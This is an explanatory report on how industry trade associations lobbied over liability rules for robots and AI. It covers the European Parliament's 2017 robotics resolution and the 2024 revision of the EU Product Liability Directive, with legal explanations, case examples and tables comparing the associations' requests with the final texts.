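# Industry trade associations and liability rules for AI and robots, 2017 to 2026

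## Trade associations and the law of liability

A trade association is an organisation that companies fund to represent their shared interests, including to lawmakers. Liability law decides who must compensate whom for harm. Companies that make or use robots and artificial intelligence (AI) systems have money at stake in those rules, and between 2017 and 2026 their associations tried to shape them in the European Union (EU) and the United States. Their efforts in the EU concerned a 2017 European Parliament resolution on robots, the revision of the Product Liability Directive (the EU law on compensation for defective products), a proposed AI Liability Directive that the European Commission withdrew in 2025, and the AI Act of 2024. Their efforts in the United States concerned SB 1047 (a California bill on the largest AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024), the state AI laws that followed,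 and a campaign for federal law to override state rules.

### A warehouse robot injures a worker

Suppose a warehouse robot that moves shelves swings into an aisle and breaks a kneeling worker's leg. Several companies were involved. The robot maker built the machine and chose its sensors. An AI developer (a "provider" in EU law) wrote the software that recognises people. An integrator may have installed the robots and programmed them for this particular building. The employer, which is the system's deployer, or user, decided where the robots would run and trained the staff.

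Injured workers often cannot sue their employers. In the United States, workers' compensation insurance pays injured employees regardless of fault and in return usually bars them from suing the employer for negligence. In Michigan, according to the legal information site FindLaw, an employer is generally not liable in court for an employee's death unless it resulted from an intentional act. German accident insurance works in much the same way. In 2025, Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, sued Tesla and the robot maker Fanuc for $51 million, alleging that an industrial robot's arm struck him while he was helping an engineer take the machine apart. According to Manufacturing Dive, a trade news site, Tesla asked the court to dismiss the claim because workers' compensation was his only remedy under California law. Where that argument succeeds, any lawsuit has to be against the robot's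 maker, the integrator or the software developer.

The type of liability determines what the worker must then prove. Fault-based liability is the ordinary rule in EU countries. *EU liability rules for the age of artificial intelligence* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2021), a study supported by Vodafone and Google, lists its three conditions: fault, damage and a causal link between them. The damage, a broken leg, is easy to show. To prove fault, the worker must identify what a careful company would have done, such as testing the software on kneeling people, and show that this company did not do it. To prove causation, the worker must show that the omission led to the collision.

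Under strict liability, the defendant is liable without any proof of carelessness. In a product liability claim, the worker must still prove that the robot was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the injury. A stricter form, which many European countries apply to cars, railways or aircraft, requires no defect. It applies whenever the risk of the activity materialises and hurts someone. The legal scholar Christiane Wendehorst, in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, would reserve the term "strict liability" for this second form. Most people in the policy debate use it for both, which causes some confusion because a company can accept one form and fear the other. Buiten and colleagues point out that legislators often soften strict regimes by capping damages or limiting the types of loss covered.

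The law can take a middle course between fault-based and strict liability by keeping the requirement of fault but shifting the burden of proof, the duty to prove the facts on which a claim depends. It usually does so through a rebuttable presumption, which means the court takes a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. Much of the European argument over AI liability has concerned these presumptions.

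### Why the proof is hard

AI makes each of these claims harder to prove, for reasons set out in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies for the European Commission. The first reason is opacity. If a smoke detector stays silent because of bad wiring, an electrician can see the fault. If the firmware is wrong, someone has to analyse the code. If the software learned its behaviour from data, even analysing the code may not reveal why the detector failed, and the victim must pay experts before knowing whether the claim is sound.

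Autonomy causes a different difficulty, because a robot may respond to an unforeseen situation in a way nobody chose. If the developer used the best knowledge available when the product went on sale, it is hard to say who was careless. It is also hard to identify a defect. Buiten and colleagues suggest that courts may have to judge autonomous systems by their overall failure rate, since a single error is weak evidence of whether a system is acceptably safe. That is sensible as engineering, but an injured worker would have to produce statistics that only the manufacturer is likely to have.

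A long supply chain also makes it harder to prove who caused an accident. Suppose experts put the chance that the robot's hardware caused the accident at 40%, the recognition software at 35% and the integrator's settings at 25%. In common law countries such as the United States and Ireland, a claimant must show that a fact is more likely than not. None of the three causes reaches 50%, so the worker could lose against each company even though one of them was certainly responsible. The Expert Group reports that most European legal systems avoid this result by holding all the possible culprits liable together. Some newer approaches divide liability by probability, so on a loss of €100,000 the three would pay €40,000, €35,000 and €25,000. The Expert Group acknowledges that if everyone is held liable, a company that did nothing wrong may become the preferred target because it is easy to sue and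 able to pay.

Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, died in a Michigan car parts plant in July 2015 in an accident that involved no AI. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan set out the most likely course of events in its 2021 ruling in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. Holbrook climbed over a lowered wall between two zones of an automated line instead of using the doors, so the second zone stayed live. Its sensors were so sensitive that a four-millimetre shift in a part could make a full fixture register as empty. A robot from the neighbouring zone came in to place a new part and crushed her head. Within hours, the line was reprogrammed so that opening any one door shut everything down.

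Her husband sued three robot makers and two companies involved in the installation, as Courthouse News reported. One robot maker left the case in 2019 because none of its machines had played a part, according to Law360's page on *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. Fanuc left by agreement in June 2021. That September, more than six years after the death, the judge dismissed the company that had commissioned the line and allowed the product liability claims against the integrator, Prodomax, to continue. Prodomax had argued that nobody could have foreseen a worker climbing the wall, but the judge answered that the wall was there to stop people from climbing it.

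The judge also held that the line's control program was a "product". The defendants wanted this ruling because Michigan's product liability statute caps damages, and the widower hoped to escape the cap with an ordinary negligence claim. Classing software as a product therefore does not always help the victim. American courts have mostly held that software is not a product, and the law firm Faegre Drinker, in *Software Liability* (2022), thought the decision might be an outlier.

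Access to evidence can matter as much as the legal test. Hinterdobler says he asked Tesla several times for video footage of the accident and did not get it. The Expert Group proposed that producers build recording functions into technology where the records would show what went wrong. It also proposed that if a defendant cannot or will not produce those records, the court should presume the missing fact against that defendant.

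### Safety rules and how they reach the courtroom

Liability rules apply after harm has happened, while safety rules tell companies what they must do before and while they sell a product. The EU's AI Act is a safety law in this sense. Public authorities enforce its safety and transparency duties, but a fine on a robot maker does not compensate an injured warehouse worker.

A worker can still win by showing that the robot did not meet a safety rule. The Expert Group recommended that the burden of proof should then switch, so that the company has to show that the breach did not cause the injury, that the company was not at fault, or that the product had no defect. This would apply if, for example, the law required robots that share a floor with people to stop when someone comes within reach, and the worker showed that this model did not. The Expert Group's own example is a connected kettle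 that fails a cybersecurity rule. If hackers then get into the owner's home network in the way such gaps typically allow, the kettle's maker has to prove that they got in through another device. Only rules adopted by lawmakers would count, not industry's own technical standards.

The experts also considered presuming that a company that followed the rules had caused no harm and was not at fault. They rejected this because the technology changes too fast for rule-makers to keep up, and because they wanted companies to keep watching for new dangers. The idea closely resembles what Americans call a safe harbour, a provision that limits liability for those who meet stated conditions.

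Versions of the experts' preferred mechanism exist in law. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), includes a rebuttable presumption that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety requirements. In many US states, breaking a safety statute can count as carelessness in itself, or at least raise a presumption of it. Hinterdobler's complaint, which The Independent quoted, accordingly lists compliance with safety standards and statutes among the duties Tesla owed him. Some statutes also contain a private right of action, which lets individuals as well as public authorities sue under the statute. An association that worries about lawsuits therefore needs to read safety bills as closely as liability bills.

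### The associations and their members

The associations in the seven episodes fall into three groups: makers of robots and machinery, technology firms, and business in general.

| Association | Whom it represents |
| --- | --- |
| International Federation of Robotics (IFR) | National robot associations, robot makers and research institutes worldwide |
| EUnited Robotics | European robot makers, integrators and suppliers |
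| VDMA | German machinery makers, more than 3,000 companies |
| Orgalim | National associations of Europe's machinery, electrical, electronics and metal industries |
| DIGITALEUROPE | National digital-industry associations, plus large companies as direct members |
| CCIA (Computer & Communications Industry Association) | Communications and technology firms, with offices in Washington and Brussels |
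| BSA (The Software Alliance) | Business software companies |
| ITI (Information Technology Industry Council) | Large technology companies, 80 of them in 2022 |
| TechNet | US technology companies, in Washington and in state capitals |
| Chamber of Progress | Technology companies that fund it as partners; it places itself on the centre-left |
| BusinessEurope | National business federations from across Europe |
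| AmCham EU | American companies that do business in Europe |
| US Chamber of Commerce | American companies of all sizes and sectors, plus local chambers |
| CalChamber | Employers in California |

The associations emphasize the jobs and investment their members provide, which legislators will notice. CCIA's *State Legislation* page credits its members with more than 1.6 million workers and over $100 billion of investment in research and development.

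The associations' memberships overlap considerably. Microsoft has belonged to BSA, ITI, DIGITALEUROPE and AmCham EU at the same time. VDMA belongs to the federation of German industry, which in turn belongs to BusinessEurope, and the IFR runs its secretariat from VDMA's offices in Frankfurt. A German robot maker can thus lobby in Brussels through several associations. Counting the signatures on a joint letter can therefore be misleading, because a dozen associations may represent far fewer than a dozen separate sets of companies.

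Members of the same association can also have different interests. BusinessEurope's federations include firms that build robots and firms that buy them, and a rule that shifts costs from the deployer to the manufacturer helps the buyers at the builders' expense. Insurers, who pay many of the claims, have interests of their own. Insurance Europe's *Product Liability Directive* (2023) announces a joint industry statement that the insurers' federation signed with BusinessEurope and the makers of home appliances.

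### From submission to statute

A submission is any document in which an association states its position to lawmakers, such as a reply to a consultation, a position paper, a joint letter or testimony at a hearing. The European Commission drafts EU law, usually after a public consultation. It may also convene expert groups, which can include associations. Its Expert Group on liability had two halves. Wendehorst, who sat in the mainly academic half, writes that the other half, on product liability, was "largely dominated by stakeholders" and never published an official report.

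After the Commission makes a proposal, the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, each work out their amendments. Negotiators for all three institutions then settle the final wording in meetings called trilogues. Associations write to the institutions at every stage, and also to national governments. An Irish government consultation received the comments on product liability that ITI (2022) had addressed to the Commission, as well as BusinessEurope's *Product Liability and AI Liability Directives*. Insurance Europe and its co-signatories timed their October 2023 statement for the start of the trilogues.

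In California, a legislator introduces a bill, and committees in both chambers hold hearings on it. Associations send letters, and committee staff list supporters and opponents in a published analysis. Lobbyists testify, often for only a minute or two, and negotiate amendments with the bill's author. If the bill passes, the associations write to the governor to ask for a signature or a veto. No single official in Brussels has that power, although the Commission can withdraw its own proposals. State lobbying has become a large part of the associations' work. CCIA reports that legislators in virtually every state introduced a bill to regulate AI in the 2025 session.

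Consumer groups, trade unions and scholars use the same routes, so a change in a bill usually has more than one possible source. For each of the seven episodes, this report compares what the associations requested with the first draft and the final law (or the last version, where no law passed). Where the final text is closer to the request than the draft was, lobbying is one explanation. But governments may have wanted the change anyway, a governor may have had political reasons for a veto, and some bills run out of time. The report therefore considers other explanations in each case, then turns to the harder problem of measuring influence across all seven.

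## The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots

The European Parliament cannot propose legislation, but it can ask the Commission to do so, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses. On 16 February 2017, Parliament used this power to ask for a directive on civil law rules for robots. Mady Delvaux, a centre-left member from Luxembourg, wrote the first draft of the text. As rapporteur for the Legal Affairs Committee, she was responsible for writing the text and steering it through Parliament. The committee had set up a working group on robots in January 2015.

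### The draft of May 2016

*Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016) proposed strict liability "as a rule" for damage by smart robots. An injured person would have to prove only the damage and that the robot's harmful behaviour caused it, not that the robot was defective. Delvaux did not settle who would pay, but suggested starting with whoever was best placed to insure against the risk.

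She also wanted compulsory insurance, which producers might have to buy for the autonomous robots they made, and a compensation fund for cases that no insurance covered. She asked the Commission to explore several options, including an individual registration number for each robot. Anyone dealing with the robot could use the number to look up its fund, the contributors and the limit on claims for property damage. In return, companies would benefit from a limit on liability. If a robot had such a fund, claims for property damage could not exceed the money in it, but claims for injury would have no such limit.

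Another option was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", with rights and obligations, including a duty to pay for the damage they caused. The nearest familiar model is a company, which the law treats as a person so that it can own money and face lawsuits. Delvaux's draft allowed a robot's fund to receive investments, donations and payments for the robot's services. The proposal followed from her view that the greater a robot's autonomy, the lower the responsibility of other parties should be. Under that view, nobody would be responsible for part of the loss, which an electronic person could cover from its own fund.

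The draft also dealt with jobs. Companies would have to disclose how many smart robots they used, how much they saved in social security contributions by using robots instead of people, and how much of their revenue came from robotics and AI. Delvaux also wanted governments to consider a general basic income. The robot industry responded to these proposals together with those on liability for accidents.

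### Industry's first objections

VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, reacted within weeks. Patrick Schwarzkopf, who ran its robotics department, told reporters at a Munich trade fair in June 2016 that a legal framework with electronic persons "could happen in 50 years but not in 10 years", according to Fortune's *Robots Could Soon Be Classified as 'Electronic Persons' in Europe* (2016). He expected the plan to be bureaucratic and hold back robotics, but he accepted that self-driving cars would need a legal framework soon. He also said that the German car industry had 13% more employees in 2015 than in 2010, while its stock of robots had grown by 17%.

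Susanne Bieller, a project manager at EUnited Robotics, the European robot makers' association, thought the draft was "trying to find solutions for problems that don't exist yet". She told Science Business, in *Treating robots like electronic people is a bad idea* (2016), that nobody could really say what would happen in 15 years. She also pointed out that the EU's Machinery Directive already provided safety standards for industrial robots. Those standards do not, however, decide who compensates an injured worker.

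### What the committee changed

Six other committees gave opinions on the Legal Affairs Committee's draft. Parltrack, a site that compiles Parliament's records, counts 926 amendments in the file. The committee's revised text, Delvaux's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), is dated 27 January. Three weeks later, Parliament adopted a shorter version as its resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

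| Idea | Draft, May 2016 | Committee report, January 2017 | Resolution, February 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liability rule | Strict liability as a rule | Strict liability or risk management, after a study by the Commission | Same as committee |
| Compulsory insurance | An option for robots generally | An option for specific categories of robots, "where relevant and necessary" | Same as committee |
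| Compensation fund | Backs up insurance and can take in a robot's earnings | Backs up insurance | Same as committee |
| Registration | Advanced robots that meet criteria set by the Commission | Specific categories, "where relevant and necessary" | Same as committee |
| Electronic persons | An option, with rights and obligations | An option "in the long run", with a duty to pay for damage | Same as committee |
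| European robotics agency | Calls for its creation | Asks the Commission to consider it | Same as committee |
| Collective claims by consumers | Absent | An option | Deleted |
| Robot tax | Company reporting for tax purposes | Examine a tax or fee | Deleted |
| Basic income | Consider seriously | Include in a wider debate | Deleted |

The committee had already weakened most of the liability ideas before the full Parliament voted. The biggest change was to strict liability, which became one of two approaches for the Commission to evaluate. The other, risk management, places liability on the person best able to reduce the risk and deal with the consequences, even if that person was not negligent. In the warehouse, this might be the integrator, who knew where people walked. A law could adopt both approaches, because strict liability determines what the victim must prove and risk management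 determines who pays.

The committee also reversed Delvaux's rule on autonomy, making a trainer's responsibility increase with the robot's ability to learn and act by itself and with the length of its training. It added that, at least for the present, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". This removed most of the reason for electronic persons, since someone was now responsible for every part of a loss. The committee still kept the idea on the list, but without rights for the robots.

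Some of the editing was careless. The committee cut the passage about a fund that could earn money for the robot but kept the "not only" that introduced it, leaving the sentence incomplete. The provisions on insurance are also inconsistent. The main text lists insurance as an option for certain categories of robots, while the annex still states that an obligatory scheme "should be established", so a reader could take either as Parliament's position.

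Some of the changes did not favour robot makers. The draft would have given investigators access to a robot's source code after an accident. The committee added input data and construction details, and it asked for advanced robots to carry a "black box" that recorded their operations and the logic behind their decisions. These changes might matter more than the choice of liability rule to someone like Hinterdobler, who says he could not get the video of his own accident.

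There is little evidence that the associations caused the committee's retreat. VDMA and EUnited had objected in public months earlier, but their remarks in the press concerned electronic persons, bureaucracy and jobs, not strict liability. Some legislators also shared the associations' outlook. Kaja Kallas, the Estonian liberal who wrote the industry committee's opinion, told Science Business that a new agency would only mean more bureaucracy and hinder innovation.

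### A tax fight with liability attached

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) published the *IFR statement on the proposed EU-wide rules on robotics* on 15 February, the day before the vote. The statement is mostly about a robot tax. The IFR argued that such a tax would deter investment and that governments should tax profits instead of the machines that produce them. According to the IFR, robots had accounted for 10% of economic growth in 17 EU countries between 1993 and 2007, and automation had added more than 11 million jobs in the EU over 11 years.

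The IFR devoted a few lines to liability. It argued that existing standards and directives already covered product liability and safety and "do not currently need further development". It saw no need for a separate legal category for robots and considered driverless cars a matter for transport regulators. It did not discuss strict liability, insurance or the compensation fund. It opposed the register, arguing that it would support a robot tax and be expensive to run for no real value. It did not address the register's purpose in the committee's text, which was to make robots traceable and link each one to the fund that would pay its victims.

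Parliament voted the next day and dropped the tax. Sources differ on the count. The European Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. The press release carried by EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017) gives 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, as do Prodhan (2017), for Reuters, and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income provided for in robotics report*. On either count, just over three quarters of those who voted for or against were in favour.

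Parltrack lists separate votes on the paragraph about a robot tax, on both halves of the paragraph that mentioned basic income, and on several recitals (the numbered reasons at the start of the text). According to one of these recitals, traditional rules would not identify who should pay when a robot decides for itself. Parliament kept the liability recitals word for word. So the same members who sided with the robot industry on the tax rejected its claim that existing liability law was enough.

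Delvaux blamed a "right-wing coalition" of the liberal, centre-right and conservative groups, which she said had "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market". Prodhan reported that the IFR welcomed the outcome. The IFR's statement probably came too late to shape the groups' amendments, although private lobbying may have started earlier. Parties of the centre and right also had their own reasons to dislike a new tax. Parliament also deleted the option of collective claims by consumers against manufacturers. This helped the IFR's members, but neither the IFR nor EUnited mentioned it in their February statements.

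### EUnited's forecast

EUnited responded on 21 February with *EUnited Robotics warns against over-regulation of European robotics sector* (2017). Its chairman, Walter Zulauf, welcomed the rejection of a robot tax and noted that Germany, with 183,000 industrial robots, had record employment, while France, with 32,000, had high unemployment. This comparison is weak evidence about how robots affect employment, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

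On liability, EUnited went further than the IFR. It considered the existing rules "future-proof for industrial robot applications", though it accepted that self-driving cars might require a review of liability in transport. It argued that compulsory insurance, a fund and registration would impose huge costs on small and medium-sized companies and bring no benefits. It gave no figures, and it did not mention that the resolution limited insurance and registration to categories of robots where they were necessary. It also did not take up the offer of limited liability for companies that paid into a fund, which was still among the options and might have appealed to some of its members.

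EUnited rejected electronic personhood because it did not expect any robot on the market in the next ten to fifteen years to be so autonomous that the people or companies designing, making and operating it could not be held accountable. The resolution had asked for rules on developments foreseeable over the same period, which ends between 2027 and 2032. Five months before EUnited made this forecast, Bieller had told a journalist that nobody could see 15 years ahead. The section on how positions changed considers how the forecast has held up.

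The forecast also covered only part of the dispute. Even when a robot maker is accountable in principle, opaque software and a long supply chain can keep an injured worker from proving the claim, and a robot with little autonomy can have both. Parliament's recitals also failed to separate accountability from proof, because they presented autonomy as the main reason the old rules would fail. An answer about autonomy therefore responded to Parliament's argument but did not address the problem of proof.

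EUnited also complained that the resolution defined robots too vaguely and lumped together self-driving cars, medical devices, toys, industrial robots, software and consumer electronics. This was partly right. The resolution required a "smart robot" to have "at least a minor physical support", which excludes pure software. But the robot had only to gain autonomy through sensors or data exchange and adapt its behaviour to its surroundings, and learning was optional, so many machines would qualify. Elsewhere Parliament treated "robots and artificial intelligence" as one subject, which again included software. The EU-funded Robolaw project, whose reports fed into the resolution, had already given up on a general definition and instead did case studies of driverless vehicles, prostheses, surgical robots and robot companions.

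### Critics of personhood outside the industry

Electronic personhood attracted most of the headlines, and some of its opponents were independent of the robot makers. A study commissioned for the Legal Affairs Committee had called legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but Parliament kept the idea in the resolution.

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, called personhood "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist" in Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017). Bieller had used a similar phrase, but added "yet". She and Schwarzkopf objected mainly that the proposal was too early, which leaves room for it later. Winfield objected on principle that robots "are and should remain" artefacts and that humans are the responsible agents. He also disagreed with the associations about almost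 everything else in the text. He wanted the European agency that the IFR called bureaucratic overhead, and he argued that people trust airliners partly because regulators certify them strictly and investigate accidents thoroughly. He was also glad that the draft had brought up basic income.

Opposition to electronic personhood is therefore weak evidence of a critic's view of liability. A critic could reject it because it might let manufacturers escape liability, or because it seemed a needless burden on them.

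### The Commission's reply

The Commission responded on 16 May 2017 with a list of studies and funding plans that included no directive on robots, according to Covington & Burling lawyers writing in the National Law Review. It declined to set up an agency and proposed a high-level advisory body. It would consider whether a legal definition of smart robots was necessary, and EUnited had raised a similar doubt. Its plans covered insurance only for autonomous cars, the one product for which VDMA and EUnited had accepted that new rules might be needed.

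Registration and personhood do not appear in the lawyers' account of the Commission's plans. The Commission never proposed a general register of robots tied to compensation. The AI Act later created an EU database for certain high-risk AI systems, but it is meant for public oversight and has no fund attached. The Expert Group concluded in 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because existing persons could and should answer for the harm, and Parliament itself dropped the idea in its 2020 resolution on AI liability.

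Strict liability stayed under consideration for longer. The Commission agreed to assess risk-based liability regimes, and it had already begun to evaluate whether the 1985 Product Liability Directive was adequate for advanced robots and autonomous systems. The IFR had told Parliament that this law needed no further development. The Covington lawyers thought existing legislation and standards were "not sufficient" for future robots.

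## The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The European Commission finished its evaluation of the 1985 Product Liability Directive in 2018. According to its 2022 impact assessment, the evaluation found that the directive worked well on the whole, but that its definitions were hard to apply to digital products and that people injured by complex products found their claims hard to prove. Most industry associations first argued against a revision and then tried to limit it. They lost on the biggest question, whether software is a product, but did better on some details.

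### The 1985 rules and software

The 1985 directive made producers strictly liable because production had become so complex that victims could rarely prove carelessness. It covered death, injury and damage to consumer property worth more than €500. The producer's liability ended ten years after the product went on sale. Victims could still sue under national fault-based rules, which cover more kinds of loss.

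Producers had several defences. Under the "later-defect defence", a producer was not liable if the defect had probably appeared after the product went on sale. Under the development risk defence, it was not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Each country could abolish this defence in its own law.

These rules treated a product as finished when it left the factory. If a warehouse robot received a faulty update three years after delivery, the maker could try the later-defect defence, because the robot had no defect when the maker sold it. The directive defined a product as any movable item, and lawyers disagreed about whether software counted. Lost data did not qualify as damage. Someone who ordered a dangerous product from outside the EU through an online marketplace might have no importer to sue.

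BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, considered the burden of proof a major obstacle for claimants. In *Adapting civil liability rules to the new digital technologies* (BEUC, 2022), it cited a 2018 Commission finding that 53% of rejected claims failed because the claimant could not prove the defect and its link to the damage. The figure does not show how many of those claims were valid, since claims about safe products should also fail for this reason.

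### What businesses and others told the Commission

The Commission held a public consultation from 18 October 2021 to 10 January 2022. Its questionnaire, available in 24 languages, received 291 replies, including 122 from individual EU citizens, 60 from business associations, 50 from companies, 10 from consumer organisations and 16 from other non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Germany accounted for 108 replies. Anyone could answer, so the percentages don't measure public opinion. The questionnaire also asked about AI-specific rules, which the Commission later proposed separately as the AI Liability Directive.

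On several product liability questions the two sides were far apart:

| Statement | Businesses that agreed | Consumer groups, NGOs and citizens that agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Producers should be liable for failing to provide security updates | 31% | 93% |
| Producers should be liable for damage to data | 18% | 87% |
| Producers should be liable for data protection infringements | 18% | 86% |
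| Defects and causation are at least moderately hard to prove (average for four types of complex product) | 38% | 95% |

Businesses were less united on software. Excluding members of the public, 122 of 155 respondents, including 70 businesses, agreed that the directive should compensate people for harm from defective software that controls how a product works. Only 87 agreed when the software was supplied separately for use on a product. Businesses accounted for nearly all of the drop, falling from 70 to 37, while other respondents went from 52 to 50. Many businesses, then, accepted strict liability for built-in software but not for standalone programs.

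The position papers show a similar split. Chambers of commerce and big software companies mostly wanted digital content left out. The associations of car parts suppliers, drug makers and German medical device makers leaned towards including it. One likely reason is that the maker of a physical product is already liable for the software inside it, and is better off if the software supplier is liable too.

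Some of the results are weaker than they look. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran (2022) reported that 75% of respondents other than members of the public wanted to ease the burden of proof for technically complex products. According to the Commission's figures, this was 67 of the 89 respondents who already favoured new legislation, or 40% of all 168 who answered that part. The answers on online marketplaces are also hard to interpret. Of 280 respondents, 179 agreed that the directive needed to protect people who bought through online marketplaces, but only 81 agreed with a very similar statement and 126 disagreed.

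The Commission asked only people who knew the directive in detail about the development risk defence, and 58% of them represented business. A narrow majority, 57 of 112, opposed abolishing the defence. The most popular change, with 44 of 112 in favour, was to deny the defence for AI products that keep learning while in use.

Seven governments also stated their positions at a workshop on 1 February 2022. All seven wanted the directive to cover software, but they were vague about which kinds. Two large countries urged caution on the burden of proof, while two small ones wanted to reverse it in some cases.

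### The letter of August 2022

On 24 August 2022, five weeks before the Commission published its proposal, nine associations wrote to the commissioners Thierry Breton and Didier Reynders. The signatories included CCIA, ITI, the app developers' group ACT and business groups from Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Lithuania. The Polish group published the letter, *The upcoming revision of the EU liability framework* (ZPP, 2022), which made four requests.

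The associations first asked the Commission to keep standalone software out of the definition of a product. They argued that software cannot physically act on a person or property, that bugs are inherent in software development, and that programs keep changing. They added that strict liability for updates could discourage companies from maintaining their products.

The trade associations also opposed compensation for "non-material" damage, such as privacy infringements and psychological harm. They argued that companies could not easily predict or measure this kind of damage, and that victims might claim twice because data protection law already covered some of these losses.

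They also objected to reversing the burden of proof for all AI and software, which would require companies to prove their products were safe. They wanted lawmakers to consider easing or reversing it only in very specific cases, depending on the harm and on how opaque the product was. They opposed strict liability for online marketplaces that merely connect buyers and sellers. To help people injured by imported goods, they suggested making the foreign manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU liable.

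The associations' claim that software cannot hurt anyone is a weak argument against strict liability. If it were true, strict liability for injuries would cost software firms very little, because nobody would have an injury to claim for. The claim is also doubtful, since an app that tells a diabetic to inject the wrong dose of insulin can cause serious harm without touching anyone. The point about updates is stronger, because a firm that changes its program every week has many more chances to introduce a defect than a firm that sells a kettle.

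The associations also wrote that they knew of no evidence that the existing burden of proof disadvantaged consumers. They did not mention or dispute the 53% figure that BEUC had cited seven months earlier from the Commission's own evaluation.

### Two joint statements in 2023

The Commission's proposal of 28 September 2022 treated software as a product and eased the burden of proof. A wider group of industries now objected. EuroCommerce, the retailers' federation, published a joint statement, *Proposed Product Liability Directive revision may undermine Europe's competitiveness*, which Livraghi (2023) posted for Orgalim on 16 May 2023 as *Joint Industry Statement on the Product Liability Directive*.

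By then, the position on software had softened. The statement no longer asked lawmakers to leave software out. It asked for more investigation of the effects of including it. The other requests were to:

- prevent mass claims driven by profit-seeking litigation funders;
- narrow the definition of damage and the factors that make a product defective;
- limit court orders to disclose evidence;
- narrow or remove the provisions easing the burden of proof;
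- restore the 1985 directive's lower and upper financial thresholds.

The lower threshold was the €500 minimum for property damage, and the upper one was a cap that countries could set on a producer's total liability for injuries from identical items with the same defect.

In October, just before the trilogues, twelve associations asked for a "major rethink". According to Insurance Europe, they included BusinessEurope, DIGITALEUROPE, Orgalim, the drug makers' association and two medical technology associations. None of the nine signatories of the August 2022 letter was among them. Software firms had led the campaign before the proposal, but manufacturers, retailers and insurers were more prominent afterwards.

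The associations did not get the rethink they had sought. In *Neue Europäische Produkthaftung*, the legal scholar Danda describes the trilogue debate as largely free of conflict. Member states' ambassadors confirmed the compromise on 24 January 2024, three months after the associations' statement (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024). Parliament approved it in March, and the directive entered into force on 8 December 2024.

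| Request | 2022 proposal | Directive 2024/2853 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep standalone software out | Software is a product (Art. 4) | Software is a product (Art. 4) | Lost |
| Exclude privacy harm | Not covered | Not covered (recital 24) | Won |
| Exclude psychological harm | Covered if medically recognised (Art. 4) | Covered if medically recognised (Art. 6) | Lost |
| Exclude data loss | Covered unless the data served only professional purposes (Art. 4) | Covered only if the data served no professional purpose (Art. 6) | Partly won |
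| Limit disclosure of evidence | Claimants can obtain it (Art. 8) | Both sides can obtain it (Art. 9) | Partly won |
| Do not reverse the burden of proof | Presumptions (Art. 9) | Presumptions, slightly wider (Art. 10) | Partly won |
| No strict liability for marketplaces | Liable in limited cases (Art. 7) | Liable in limited cases (Art. 8) | Partly won |
| Exclude all open-source software, in an article | Non-commercial only, in a recital | Non-commercial only, in Art. 2 | Partly won |
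| Keep the development risk defence | Kept everywhere (Art. 10) | Kept, but countries can opt out (Arts. 11 and 18) | Partly won |
| Restore financial thresholds | None | None | Lost |
| Curb mass claims and litigation funding | No new limits | No new limits | Lost |

A "won" or "partly won" in the table does not mean that lobbying caused the result. In several rows the proposal had already met part of the request.

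### Software and what counts as damage

The final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, whether it is installed, accessed through the cloud or rented as a service. The recitals name AI systems as software and treat their providers as manufacturers. Information is not a product, so the maker of an e-book or the author of source code alone is not liable under the directive. A digital service that a product depends on, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, counts as a component if the manufacturer controls it.

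The manufacturer also remains responsible for longer. It cannot use the defence that a defect arose after the product was placed on the market if the cause was software or an update within its control, or the lack of an update needed for safety. A product stays within its control for as long as it is able to supply updates. This partly answers the associations' warning about discouraging maintenance, because a company that stops issuing safety updates can still be liable. Releasing an improved version does not alone make the old one defective. A firm might still hesitate to add new features, since they are not needed for safety and can introduce faults.

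ITI made a more technical objection, that the usual categories of defect do not fit software. A factory can produce one bad brake among thousands of good ones, but every copy of a program is identical, so manufacturing defects hardly occur. Design defects depend on which harms a developer could foresee, and ITI considered foreseeing them nearly impossible for general-purpose AI. The directive avoids these categories and treats a product as defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning, and a recital states that a manufacturer remains liable for harm from a product designed to be able to develop unexpected behaviour. ITI had asked lawmakers to clarify how this would work when the learning happens outside the developer's control. Under the directive, liability in that case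 depends on whether the manufacturer authorised the change or could still update the product.

The European Law Institute, an independent body of legal scholars and practitioners, supported including software. In its *European Commission's Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2023), a team chaired by Wendehorst called the proposal "predominantly balanced" and the expansion cautious. The consumer group BEUC also wanted compensation for immaterial harm to be harmonised, but the institute had opposed this in the consultation, as had most industry associations.

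The associations' clearest gain in the text was on data. Under the proposal, a freelancer who kept household and business accounts in one spreadsheet could have claimed for losing it. ITI asked lawmakers to exclude data used "primarily" for work, and the final text goes further by excluding data with any professional use. The reason given in the recital is to avoid excessive litigation. EFPIA, the drug makers' federation, had given that reason for keeping the €500 threshold, but that reason also appears in the 1985 directive, so the wording does not show who persuaded the lawmakers.

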